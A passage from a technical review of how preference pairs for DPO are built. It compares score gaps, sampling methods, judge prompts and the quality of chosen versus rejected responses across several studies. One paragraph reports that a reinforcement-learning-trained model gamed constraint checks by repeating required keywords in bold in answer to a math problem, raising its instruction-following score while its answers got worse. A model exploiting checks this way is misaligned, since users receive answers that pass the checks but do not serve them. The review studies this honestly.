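| Constraints per training prompt | Gap | Comparison of gaps | Comparison of sampling methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 79.0 | 79.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 77.9 | 79.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 74.8 | 77.9 |
| 5 | 3 | 76.5 | 77.6 |
| 5 | 2 | 75.0 | 77.3 |
| 5 | 1 | 73.4 | 75.6 |

In the last column, a gap of two does about as well as a gap of three. A gap of one still does worse, but on four-constraint prompts it now trails a gap of three by 1.6 points, down from 4.2. The 4:3 pairs from tree search change the most, rising from 75.65 to 79.59, about the same as the 79.48 of the 4:1 pairs.

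Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Kim and colleagues varied the number of responses per prompt from 4 to 64 on five-constraint prompts, keeping the score targets fixed at 4:1 or 4:2. The trained models' scores rose until about 32 responses, then leveled off or fell slightly. Because the targets were fixed, extra responses couldn't widen the gap or raise the chosen responses' scores, but they could supply more pairs and allow more prompts to contribute one.

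Some evidence also suggests that dataset size does not have a large effect. Huang and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on 5,000, 15,000 and 20,000 pairs, and the share of constraints it met stayed between 80% and 81%. Kim and colleagues may have used smaller datasets, and they trained with a much lower learning rate, so the number of training steps may have mattered more in their experiments.

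### A second test of gap size

Huang and colleagues also tested gap size, with 5,000 pairs in each dataset. They reversed any constraint the chosen response failed, so that it met every constraint. For example, if the response was too long for a limit of 200 words, they changed the prompt to ask for at least 200 words. The gap was then the number of constraints on which the chosen and rejected responses differed.

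Two tests covered longer conversations. SysBench measures how well a model follows standing instructions over five turns, and Multi-IF extends IFEval to three turns.

| Gap | SysBench, constraints met | SysBench, all constraints met | Multi-IF, turn 1 | Multi-IF, turn 2 | Multi-IF, turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 83.2 | 69.9 | 76.5 | 68.8 | 61.3 |
| 2 | 82.9 | 70.3 | 75.5 | 67.3 | 59.8 |
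| 1 | 80.9 | 67.7 | 75.1 | 66.6 | 59.4 |

A gap of one again scored lowest throughout. On SysBench, a gap of two scored as well as a larger one, but on Multi-IF its scores were closer to those of a gap of one.

This experiment is less clean than Kim and colleagues' because GPT-4o mini judged whether responses met the constraints, and a single mistake can erase or reverse a gap of one constraint. Huang and colleagues cite such mistakes as one reason larger gaps did better. Both studies trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so their agreement is weak evidence that the result holds for larger or newer models.

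### Mixing large and small gaps

The effects of mixing are small, so chance variation in the scores matters. With 16 responses to each of IFEval's 541 prompts, random variation in the responses gives each score a standard error of less than half a point.

Training adds more variation. Yamashita and colleagues trained each of their methods three times on checkable instructions. The overall score for a version of DPO had a standard deviation of 0.6 points on one test and 0.4 on another. Some other methods varied by one or two points. If Kim and colleagues' runs had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, two runs on equally good data could easily differ by a point.

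In their main test of mixing, Kim and colleagues began with 4:1 pairs from tree search and replaced some of the rejected responses with ones that met two or three constraints. The number of pairs stayed the same.

| Constraints per training prompt | Met by rejected responses | IFEval | Four constraints | Five constraints | Six constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 78.49 | 39.03 | 22.19 | 14.89 |
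| 4 | 1 or 2 | 79.77 | 38.97 | 21.99 | 15.24 |
| 4 | 1, 2 or 3 | 79.97 | 39.31 | 22.19 | 15.89 |
| 5 | 1 | 78.88 | 39.55 | 21.88 | 14.59 |
| 5 | 1 or 2 | 78.50 | 37.67 | 21.29 | 14.39 |
| 5 | 1, 2 or 3 | 78.47 | 39.03 | 22.63 | 15.25 |

On four-constraint prompts, the mixtures gained 1.28 and 1.48 points on IFEval. On five-constraint prompts, they lost about 0.4 points.

Even the gain on four-constraint prompts is uncertain. Kim and colleagues' comparison of gaps includes a dataset described the same way as the first row, but with an IFEval score of 79.48 instead of 78.49. This is probably a separate run rather than a typing error, because the scores on the other tests also differ, at 39.16, 20.39 and 14.11. Against that run, the IFEval gains shrink to 0.29 and 0.49 points, which is well within what chance could produce.

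The same substitution makes mixing look better on the two hardest tests. The broader mixture's gain rises from 0 to 1.80 points on five-constraint prompts and from 1.00 to 1.78 on six-constraint ones. The choice of baseline run therefore affects the result about as much as mixing does.

Kim and colleagues ran two more series in which the chosen responses varied as well. Over all four series and four tests, the broadest mixture beat the starting dataset eight times, lost seven times and tied once, with an average gain of less than 0.2 points. They write in their abstract that combining high and low contrast "often yields the best performance". The numbers support the more cautious description in the text of the December 2024 version, where they call the results "too mixed to yield a definitive conclusion".

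Replacing some large-gap pairs with small-gap pairs caused no clear loss, so a developer who runs out of large-gap pairs can probably add small-gap ones.

### Shared prefixes

To test the effect of shared prefixes, Kim and colleagues compared tree search with rejection sampling on 24 combinations of prompt difficulty and response scores, including some mixtures. Tree search scored higher on IFEval in 19 of them, and its average advantage across all 24 was 0.5 points.

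Tree search helped most for pairs with a gap of one, adding an average of 1.5 points on IFEval and 3.2 on the four-constraint test. For larger gaps, it added only 0.4 and 1.0 points, respectively.

This result fits the theory that a shared prefix improves credit assignment, which is hardest when only one constraint separates two unrelated responses. If the shared prefixes also caused likelihood displacement, the displacement didn't cancel the benefit.

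The stronger results at small gaps also help explain why tree search was more consistent than rejection sampling. On four-constraint prompts, IFEval scores for datasets with a single gap ranged from 76.74 to 80.06 with rejection sampling and from 77.89 to 79.94 with tree search. Kim and colleagues suggest that tree search may therefore be useful when response quality is hard to measure. They don't think the gain justifies the added complexity in ordinary settings.

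The comparison doesn't prove that the shared prefix caused the improvement. Tree search also steers the model toward promising partial responses, and the two methods may have produced suitable pairs for different prompts. A cleaner test would be to cut ordinary responses at a random point and have the model finish each one twice, which would create pairs that share a prefix without any search.

### Harder training prompts

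Kim and colleagues also compared training prompts with four, five and six constraints, keeping the gap and the number of pairs fixed.

| Constraints per training prompt | Pairs | Rejection sampling, IFEval | Rejection sampling, six-constraint test | Tree search, IFEval | Tree search, six-constraint test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3:0 | 79.70 | 14.27 | 78.94 | 14.40 |
| 5 | 4:1 | 79.51 | 14.70 | 78.72 | 14.25 |
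| 6 | 5:2 | 77.83 | 12.28 | 78.13 | 14.45 |
| 4 | 3:1 | 79.36 | 14.78 | 79.12 | 15.66 |
| 5 | 4:2 | 78.58 | 13.61 | 77.53 | 15.20 |
| 6 | 5:3 | 76.73 | 12.87 | 77.18 | 12.84 |

Models trained on four-constraint prompts usually did better than those trained on six-constraint prompts, even when the test prompts had six constraints. The exception was tree search with a gap of three, where the two did equally well on the six-constraint test. Four and five constraints gave similar results at a gap of three, so most of the drop there came from adding the sixth constraint. Kim and colleagues suggest that very hard prompts overwhelm the model. They also note that hard prompts yield fewer usable pairs because the model rarely writes a good enough response.

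These datasets differ in more than difficulty. A gap of three is three quarters of the constraints in a four-constraint prompt but only half in a six-constraint one. Conflicts, where the rejected response meets a constraint that the chosen response fails, also become more common. The chosen response fails one constraint in every dataset. If all constraints are equally hard, the rejected response meets that constraint in none of the 3:0 pairs, 20% of the 4:1 pairs and 33% of the 5:2 pairs. Training on chosen responses that meet every constraint, at every difficulty, would remove the conflicts.

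Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, found that training on prompts with more constraints helped. Each training prompt had at least one constraint, and they varied the maximum from one to six. Maximums of five or six gave better results on IFEval than a maximum of three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints. They also introduced IFBench, a test with 58 new constraint types and at most two constraints per prompt. The best result on IFBench also came from training with more than one constraint per prompt.

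The two findings don't necessarily conflict. Pyatkin and colleagues' datasets kept easy prompts alongside the hard ones, whereas every prompt in Kim and colleagues' hardest dataset had six constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which scores new responses throughout training and can reward each constraint separately. It doesn't need a pair of responses with particular scores, so hard prompts may be easier to use with it.

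### Reinforcement learning on the same instructions

Pyatkin and colleagues also compared DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Both methods used the same prompts and verifiers. For DPO, the team collected responses from five other models and built 31,751 pairs, each with a chosen response that met every constraint and a rejected response that failed at least one. They started from two versions of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, one trained only with SFT and one that had already been through general DPO training.

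| Starting model | Further training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | DPO | 76.89 | 25.2 |
| SFT only | GRPO | 85.77 | 28.6 |
| SFT and DPO | DPO | 79.67 | 29.3 |
| SFT and DPO | GRPO | 89.65 | 30.6 |

GRPO scored about nine or ten points higher than DPO on IFEval but only one to three points higher on IFBench. The supply of pairs may have limited DPO. Of the responses that met every constraint, 54% were for prompts with a single constraint and only 2% were for prompts with five, so the hardest prompts contributed very few pairs.

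Yamashita and colleagues' results suggest that the DPO loss itself isn't the problem. They trained Qwen3-4B on data that Pyatkin and colleagues had released, using new responses from the policy throughout. On test prompts with one to five constraints, DPO reached 61.0% and the better of two GRPO versions reached 57.1%, averaged over three runs. On a second dataset, both methods reached about 89%. Kim and colleagues also used responses from the model they trained, but kept them fixed during training, so their results on gap size may not hold when new pairs replace the old ones as the model improves.

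Constraint scores can also rise while the rest of the answer gets worse. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained one model with reinforcement learning, its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, but its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In one case, a trained model responded to a math problem by repeating the required keywords in bold. With a reward model's score added to the training signal, the model scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and 86.1 on IFEval.

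Kim and colleagues measured only whether responses met their constraints. A dataset with large gaps could therefore have produced the highest scores while making the answers less useful.

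## Experiments with open-ended answers scored by a judge

Code can't check the answers to most chatbot requests, so researchers score them with a reward model or a judge. In 2024, a common recipe was to sample about five responses per prompt and pair the highest scorer with the lowest. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) call this the conventional practice in *Finding the Sweet Spot*. In later experiments, including theirs, the pairs with the widest score gaps were often not the best for training, which seems to contradict Kim and colleagues' results on checkable constraints.

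### Early evidence for large gaps

In *RS-DPO*, Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024) had a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B write 16 responses to each of 10,300 prompts and scored the responses with a reward model. They tested the trained models on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers to 80 two-turn questions from 1 to 10, and on 300 questions from the first version of AlpacaEval.

Pairing the best response with the worst gave 5.34 on MT-Bench and a 72.5% win rate on AlpacaEval. Pairing the best with a random other response gave 5.07 and 70.0%. The chosen responses were the same, so the difference came from the rejected ones. On a second set of prompts, best-against-worst again scored higher on MT-Bench, by 0.2, but scored 0.7 points lower on AlpacaEval. The AlpacaEval scores have standard errors of about 2.6 points, so neither AlpacaEval difference is good evidence that one pairing is better.

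Their own method keeps every pair whose gap exceeds a threshold. They varied the threshold in two ways. With both converted to points on the reward model's scale, all seven runs fit in one table.

| Minimum gap | Pairs | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.20 | 12,795 | 5.44 | 73.8% |
| 2.08 | 16,160 | 5.43 | 71.3% |
| 1.91 | 22,951 | 5.40 | 71.0% |
| 1.73 | 32,640 | 5.49 | 74.2% |
| 1.56 | 45,668 | 5.51 | 76.9% |
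| 1.39 | 63,796 | 5.31 | 77.3% |
| 1.39 | 63,938 | 5.36 | 79.7% |

The last two datasets are almost identical, yet their AlpacaEval scores differ by 2.3 points, which gives a rough idea of the noise. A lower threshold lets in smaller gaps, but it also adds pairs and training steps. When Khaki and colleagues cut the dataset with the highest threshold to 10,300 pairs, the model trained on it scored 5.37 on MT-Bench, about the same as the model trained on best-against-worst pairs. The results support avoiding very small gaps, but they don't show that the largest gap is best.

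In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) report a similar test that they ran in 2024 on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. GPT-4o rated the answers from 0 to 6. Raising the minimum rating gap from 1 to 5 cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, but the win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%, with the best result at 3. They trained each setting once. Because a minimum gap of 1 also includes pairs with larger gaps, tests of this kind can't show what small gaps do on their own.

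### Moderate gaps in the AIR experiments

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) grouped pairs into bands by the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses. The experiments started with the SFT-only version of Tülu 3 8B and used prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. Each prompt had eight responses, four from Tülu and four from a pool of other open models. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored each response from 0 to 9. Each training run used plain DPO for one pass over a dataset of 30,000 pairs. The tests were MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and three others that cover real user requests, math, coding and reasoning.

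Gaps of 2 or 3 points worked best. The table shows how far the other two bands fell behind.

| Gap | Average of all tests | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.29 | −3.35 | −0.2 |
| 4 or more | −5.42 | −7.42 | −11.8 |

Small gaps therefore beat large ones by about four points on average, the reverse of what Kim and colleagues found. Moderate gaps also did best when Qwen2.5-72B replaced Llama as the judge. A drop of 11.8 points is hard to attribute to chance, although He and colleagues don't report repeated runs.

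The next experiment varied how high the responses scored while keeping the mix of score gaps between chosen and rejected responses the same. Training on pairs whose chosen response scored 8 or 9 beat training on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less by 9.35 points on average, and by 17.1 on Arena-Hard. Tülu's own responses averaged 6.69, so the low-scoring pairs often taught the model to prefer answers below its usual standard. The rejected responses also scored higher when the chosen ones did, so this test can't separate the effects of the two.

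Some of the penalty for large gaps could come from low scores rather than from the gaps themselves. A gap of 4 or more requires a rejected response that scores 5 or less, and the setup did not keep the chosen scores equal across the bands. For example, a pair scored 6 and 2 counts as large-gap, while a pair scored 9 and 7 counts as moderate.

The effect was also much smaller when they added their recommendations one at a time, using 14,000 pairs. Restricting the data to moderate gaps raised the average across five tests from 42.15 to 42.60, and then requiring high scores raised it to 43.96. Gaps of 0 and 1 were the most common in their data, so an ordinary dataset probably contained few large-gap pairs to remove.

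They also recommend using prompts on which different models get similar scores. Prompts whose five sampled responses had a score variance of at most 1.5 did better than prompts with more variance, by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 on Arena-Hard. This partly repeats the earlier finding, because the variance of five whole-number scores limits the gap between the best and worst responses. The gap is at most 3 points when the variance is 1.5 or less, and at least 4 when the variance is above 3.

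### How the judge and the source of responses affect the result

He and colleagues compared six prompts for the judge. With the simplest, the judge saw one response and scored it. With the other five, it saw two responses, and some of these prompts added scoring guidelines, a request for an explanation, or a list of questions specific to the task. The simplest prompt produced the best model, which averaged 43.45 over five tests. The models from the other prompts averaged between 40.33 and 41.75, and the most elaborate prompt produced the lowest score. The simplest prompt also did best with Qwen as the judge and with a different set of instructions, but its lead over the runner-up shrank from 1.7 points to 1.5 and 0.7 respectively.

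Averaging five scores from the same judge produced a model 1.9 points worse than using a single score did, even though averaging should reduce noise. This may be because averaging breaks ties, so two responses the judge rates as equal can end up as a pair with a tiny gap. He and colleagues instead suggest that random sampling made the scores less consistent. Changes to the judge affected the results about as much as widening the gap from 1 to 2 or 3.

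The source of the responses mattered more. Training on pairs with one response from Tülu and one from another model, where either could be the chosen response, beat training on pairs from Tülu alone by 2.56 points and pairs from other models alone by 1.38. He and colleagues then kept one response from each source but fixed which source supplied the chosen response.

| Chosen | Rejected | Arena-Hard | WildBench | LiveBench | Average |
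|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Either | 34.7 | 27.98 | 25.5 | 29.39 |
| Tülu | Other models | 27.6 | 22.01 | 20.5 | 23.37 |
| Other models | Tülu | 15.9 | 12.43 | 19.3 | 15.88 |
| Before preference training | | 13.8 | 12.50 | 24.3 | 16.87 |

When Tülu's responses were always the rejected ones, the trained model performed slightly worse than the untrained one, and the entire drop was on LiveBench. He et al. suspect that the model learned to recognize the source of a response instead of its quality.

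This could also affect their test of score gaps. The models in the pool had very different average scores, from 3.59 for Phi-3 Mini to 7.13 for Llama 3.1 70B. In pairs with a gap of 4 or more, many of the rejected responses probably came from the weakest models, so they may also have had a recognizable style. The paper doesn't report which models the responses came from at each gap size.

### Choosing the rejected response from the score distribution

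Xiao and colleagues avoided this problem by taking both responses from the model they were training. They paired the best response to each prompt with the worst and varied the number of responses sampled. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 45.2% with five responses per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. Sampling more responses produces better chosen responses, so the decline after 20 must have had another cause.

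They sampled 200 responses per prompt and scored them with a reward model called ArmoRM. The scores for each prompt roughly follow a normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For each prompt, they picked the highest-scoring response, the lowest-scoring one, and the five with scores closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. These seven responses make 21 possible pairs, and they trained four models on each kind of pair, for 84 runs in all.

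The table gives the length-controlled win rates (in percent) when the chosen response was always the best of the 200. The two models marked SFT are base models that the team first fine-tuned on conversations.

| Rejected response | Llama 3 8B SFT | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B SFT | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 16.82 | 43.11 | 15.86 | 33.49 |
| μ − 2σ | 19.07 | 48.12 | 19.59 | 34.23 |
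| μ − σ | 18.58 | 47.79 | 17.33 | 31.69 |
| μ | 17.78 | 47.69 | 17.32 | 28.90 |
| μ + σ | 17.58 | 38.14 | 16.08 | 23.28 |
| μ + 2σ | 10.58 | 25.94 | 7.98 | 19.77 |
| No preference training | 7.50 | 23.75 | 6.90 | 17.63 |

All four models did best when the rejected response scored μ − 2σ. If scores are normally distributed, about 2.3% of responses score lower, so this is roughly the fifth-worst of 200. The models did badly when the chosen and rejected responses had very close scores, and they learned little when the best response was paired with one at μ + 2σ.

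The best gap here is moderate only compared with the most extreme pairs. The best of 200 normally distributed scores is on average 2.75σ above the mean, so its gap to μ − 2σ is about 4.75σ. The average gap is only 1.1σ between two random responses and 2.3σ between the best and worst of five, the standard 2024 recipe. The pairs that Xiao and colleagues recommend therefore have about twice the gap of the standard pairs.

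Their results also suggest that using the very worst response as the rejected one lowers scores, even when the size of the gap stays the same. Pairing the best response with one at μ − 2σ should give about the same gap, 4.75σ, as pairing one at μ + 2σ with the worst. But training on the pairs with the worst response gave lower scores on all four models, by 3.3 to 5.5 points. The slightly weaker chosen response explains little of this, because with the rejected response held at μ − 2σ, moving the chosen one from the best to μ + 2σ never lowered the score by more than 1.6 points.

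Pairs of best and worst responses reached the lowest training loss but not the best win rates, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The model could tell the responses apart easily but gained less from doing so. They also argue mathematically that a wide score gap saturates the logistic function and leaves little to learn. This argument is wrong because DPO's weight depends on the model margin, not on the reward model's scores. Even if those scores were used in the formula, the effect would be tiny. On one of their example prompts, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.01, so their estimate of the gap between the best and worst of 400 responses is about 0.07. The weight would then be σ(−0.07), or 0.48, instead of 0.5.

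Their practical fix is to use the worst of five random responses as the rejected response and the best of all sampled responses as the chosen one. With this rule, scores generally rose as the number of responses grew from 5 to 200, though Llama 3 8B Instruct's score dropped slightly after 100. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ. On average it is only 1.16σ below the mean, closer to μ − σ, but the table suggests that this difference lowers scores only slightly.

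### Better prompts and better rejected responses

If the worst responses are a problem, improving the prompts might help. Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) argue in *Instruction Quality Matters* that vague prompts produce useless answers, which become rejected responses that are too easy to recognize. Clearer prompts should improve the rejected response and keep the model margin from growing too quickly, so that the model can learn more from the pair.

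A judge rated 1,500 prompts on clarity, completeness and five other criteria. Llama 3 8B then generated 16 responses to each prompt, and ArmoRM scored each response.

| Prompts | Best response | Worst response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | 0.150 | 0.092 | 0.058 |
| Low quality | 0.128 | 0.063 | 0.065 |

The worst response was better for good prompts, as they argue, but the best response was better too, so the gap between them narrowed by only about a tenth. The paper doesn't measure margins or weights during training, so the claim that the pairs stay informative for longer is untested. The results fit just as well with Pan and colleagues' view that better chosen responses account for most of the improvement.

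Lee and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite weak prompts. The model wrote two responses to each prompt, and if either scored below 0.13, GPT-4o revised the prompt and the model responded again, up to three times. Training Llama 3 8B with DPO on the revised data raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 11.9% to 18.8%, while Mistral 7B's rose from 13.0% to 14.6%.

Some of the gain could come from drawing new responses until both scored well. But rewriting every prompt once, without that check, raised the Llama score to 19.5%, so repeated drawing can't explain all of it. The baseline is a bigger worry, because in a second experiment, which used a small trained model to rewrite the prompts, the original prompts alone gave 17.6% and the rewritten ones 19.0%. When the policy generated new pairs during training, rewriting added less than one point to this score in all three variants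 tested.

Rewriting can also change the task. Human reviewers found that this happened in 8.3% of 60 rewritten prompts. In one case, a request about chopping vegetables with a corkscrew became a request about using a knife.

### Why checkable constraints favored larger gaps

One explanation is that a gap can be large on one scoring scale but not on another. Suppose a model meets each of five constraints independently with probability 0.68, roughly the rate for Llama 3.1 8B in Kim and colleagues' tests. The standard deviation of its score is then about 1.04 constraints, so a gap of three constraints is about 2.9σ. That is less than the 4.75σ that worked best for Xiao and colleagues, so the two studies may not conflict. *ξ-DPO* (2026), which uses a loss with an explicit target margin, also found that datasets with small and large score gaps needed different targets. But none of these experiments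 scored the same pairs on both kinds of scale, so this explanation rests on calculation.

Noisy scores help explain why small gaps did badly. In a small check by Lee and colleagues, the reward model agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 71.4% of pairs, and errors are most common when scores are close. Noise isn't needed to explain the result, though, since Kim and colleagues also saw small gaps do badly with labels from code. Noise can't explain why the largest gaps did badly, because their labels are usually the most reliable. None of the studies deliberately varied the noise while holding the gap fixed.

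The best-supported explanation is that extreme rejected responses are bad in trivial ways. A response that fails every constraint can still be fluent and on topic, and the test measures whether the model avoids its mistakes. The worst of 200 open-ended answers may be broken or irrelevant, and the model probably avoids such answers already. Xiao and colleagues' data test part of this explanation, because comparing pairs with equal gaps shows that the worst response does harm beyond the size of the gap. However, they don't report what was wrong with those responses. Removing broken answers and repeating the comparison would be a more direct test.

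Pairing the best and worst responses from models of very different ability often produces very poor rejected responses. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) paired responses this way, and 96.7% of the rejected ones scored below 2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Length is the least tested explanation. Judges tend to favor longer answers, so a large score gap can partly reflect a difference in length, whereas in Kim and colleagues' data length counts only if a constraint mentions it. He and colleagues found no clear relation between score and average response length, which is some evidence against this explanation, but they didn't compare lengths within pairs. Xiao and colleagues corrected for length when testing their models but not when building the pairs. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) discarded pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. Applying that rule to small, moderate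 and large gaps would show how much of the difference in their results comes from length.

The two groups of studies also tested different skills, with one testing how well models follow constraints and the other mostly testing the quality of the whole answer. He et al. included IFEval in their tests, but they report only a single combined score for the larger suite it belongs to.

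## Experiments that vary the chosen and the rejected response separately

A wider quality gap can come from a better chosen response, a worse rejected one, or both. Pairing the best response with the worst changes both, so it can't show whether a model learns from the gap or from the quality of the chosen response. Four studies have tried to separate the effect of the gap from that of the chosen response's quality, but a complete separation is impossible. Changing the gap requires changing at least one response, and the chosen response can't improve at a fixed gap unless the rejected one improves too.

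### Fixing one side and varying the other

Pan and colleagues trained the SFT-only version of Tülu 3 8B, the same starting model that He and colleagues used. They took 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, a set of crowd-written conversations, and 41,633 from UltraFeedback. For each prompt they gathered five responses, mostly from existing datasets, and used a reward model to rank them as best, high, medium, low and worst. Each run made two passes through the data with β set to 0.1, and the reported test scores are averages over three runs.

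The table shows the UltraFeedback results. The last column gives the average score on IFEval, GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

| Chosen | Rejected | Gap in reward score | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of four other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 7.6 | 36.5 | 71.2 |
| Best | Low | 4.0 | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| Best | Medium | 3.3 | 34.2 | 69.9 |
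| Best | High | 2.3 | 33.6 | 69.1 |
| High | Worst | 5.3 | 30.9 | 70.4 |
| Medium | Worst | 4.4 | 26.7 | 68.6 |
| Low | Worst | 3.6 | 25.8 | 68.3 |
| No preference training | | | 12.7 | 65.0 |

Improving the chosen response from low to best raised its reward score by 4.0 points and the trained model's AlpacaEval 2 score by 10.7. Lowering the rejected response from high to worst reduced its reward score by 5.3 points but raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by only 2.9. Per point of reward, improving the chosen response therefore had about five times the effect of worsening the rejected one. Pairs with a best chosen response and a low rejected one also led to an AlpacaEval 2 score 8.7 points higher than pairs with a low chosen response and a worst rejected one, although the reward gaps were similar.

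On the other four tests, the two effects were closer in size. The same improvement in the chosen response added 2.9 points on average, and the same worsening of the rejected response added 2.2. Pan and colleagues say the effect of the rejected response has no consistent direction, but on UltraFeedback, scores on AlpacaEval 2, IFEval and MMLU all fell at every step as the rejected responses improved.

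On Open Assistant 2, better chosen responses raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 15.2 to 20.9, while the score stayed between 19.2 and 20.9 when the rejected responses changed. Training on any of the seven datasets lowered the model's IFEval score from 74.3. The low-over-worst pairs, with a gap of only 1.0, lowered it the most, to 66.5.

### Holding the gap constant

Changing only the chosen or only the rejected response also changes the quality gap between them, so Pan and colleagues built four more datasets from UltraFeedback, with large or small gaps at high or low quality. They then made another two by keeping the high-quality chosen responses and replacing the rejected ones.

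| Average score of chosen responses | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 | 76.9 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 | 76.5 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 | 75.1 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 | 74.2 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 | 73.8 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 | 72.3 |

When the gap between chosen and rejected responses was about 3.5, making both responses better raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 8.7 points. When the gap was about 1.4, it raised the score by 7.1 points. Widening the gap while keeping the same chosen responses raised the score by only 1.4 and 0.8 points.

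Pan and colleagues also give a larger estimate of the gap's effect, 3.0 to 4.6 points, from comparisons in which they describe the quality of the chosen responses as constant. However, the chosen responses in the large-gap datasets scored 0.6 and 1.4 points higher, so the smaller estimate better isolates the effect of the gap.

In the equal-gap comparisons, the chosen and rejected responses improved together, so we can't tell which was responsible. The second and fourth rows of the table give a better test of the chosen responses, because those two datasets share the same rejected responses. Their chosen responses differ by just 0.6 points, and the better ones added 3.2 on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.3 on IFEval.

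Pan and colleagues tested their theorem that DPO with freshly generated rejected responses is close to SFT by comparing the two methods on the best UltraFeedback responses. SFT raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 35.8, and DPO with fresh rejected responses raised it to 37.6. DPO on the ordinary best-over-worst pairs had given 36.5. On this test, a model could get nearly the whole gain by imitating the chosen responses.

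Instruction-following showed a different pattern. SFT left the IFEval score at 74.1, about where it started, and fresh rejected responses gave 74.5, while the fixed worst responses gave 77.4. That improvement required the contrast, which fits Kim and colleagues' finding that imitation taught their model little about checkable constraints.

The source of a rejected response can also matter more than its score. Pan and colleagues took pairs that set the best response against a low-quality one, and in 10% of them replaced the rejected response with the best of eight responses from the student itself. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4, a larger change than any they got by making rejected responses worse. With medium-quality chosen responses, the same replacement raised the score by only one point, from 26.7 to 27.7. They compare the 27.7 with 25.8, which is the result for low-quality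 chosen responses.

### Chosen responses no better than the student's own

Pan and colleagues' best responses were clearly worth copying. Geng and colleagues looked at chosen responses that weren't, beginning with a feature that is easy to count, the number of section headings in bold. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote 5.9 of them per response on average. The researchers trained copies of the model on responses with two, three or nine headings:

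| Training | Headings in chosen response | Headings in rejected response | Headings the trained model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three headings reduced the number of headings it wrote. Training it to prefer three headings to two raised the number to 81.1, and the model made nearly every word a heading. In the controls (the last two rows), reversing the labels almost eliminated headings, and training on pairs with no difference changed very little. The increase therefore came from preferring the response with more headings, not from DPO in general.

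The pairs taught the model to write more headings, but nothing in them showed how many were too many. A developer who wanted responses with three headings would have done better with SFT.

Geng and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, in which the responses differed in overall quality rather than in the number of headings. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's answers to 50,000 prompts as the chosen responses and answers from the smaller Llama 3.2 3B as the rejected ones. They then trained the 8B model on these pairs, so the chosen responses were no better than what it already wrote.

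| Training of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Average of eight tests | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9 | 78.2 |
| SFT on its own answers | 62.7 | 76.3 |
| DPO, own answers over the smaller model's | 64.3 | 80.0 |
| DPO, smaller model's answers over its own | 63.2 | 78.6 |

The gain of 0.4 points is small, although scores rose on seven of the eight tests. Reversing the pairs lowered the average but not the IFEval score, so some of the IFEval gain may come from DPO training in general.

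Training on pairs of still weaker responses also worked. The team removed from UltraFeedback all responses by models rated near or above Llama 3.2 3B. Training the 8B model on the remaining pairs raised its average to 64.5, while SFT on the same chosen responses lowered it to 56.1.

### Matching the Tülu 3 data with small models

In their most ambitious experiment, Geng and colleagues replaced the preference data of Tülu 3. In the original recipe, strong models write the responses and GPT-4o scores them, at a labeling cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead had Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct write every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct write every rejected one, without a judge, which produced about 265,000 response pairs. They also tried two other combinations of small models and tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks.

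| Model | Average | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the chosen responses | 57.5 | 63.1 | 64.0 | 17.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT only (the student) | 57.2 | 31.2 | 71.3 | 12.2 |
| Student trained on Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 42.6 | 78.6 | 36.1 |
| Student trained on Llama 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 40.9 | 75.0 | 24.9 |
| Student trained on Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 39.9 | 72.5 | 15.8 |
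| Student trained on the original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 | 42.6 | 80.4 | 32.8 |

Training on the cheap pairs worked as well as training on the original ones, even though GPT-4o rated the cheap pairs' chosen responses lower, at 3.98 out of 5 against 4.44.

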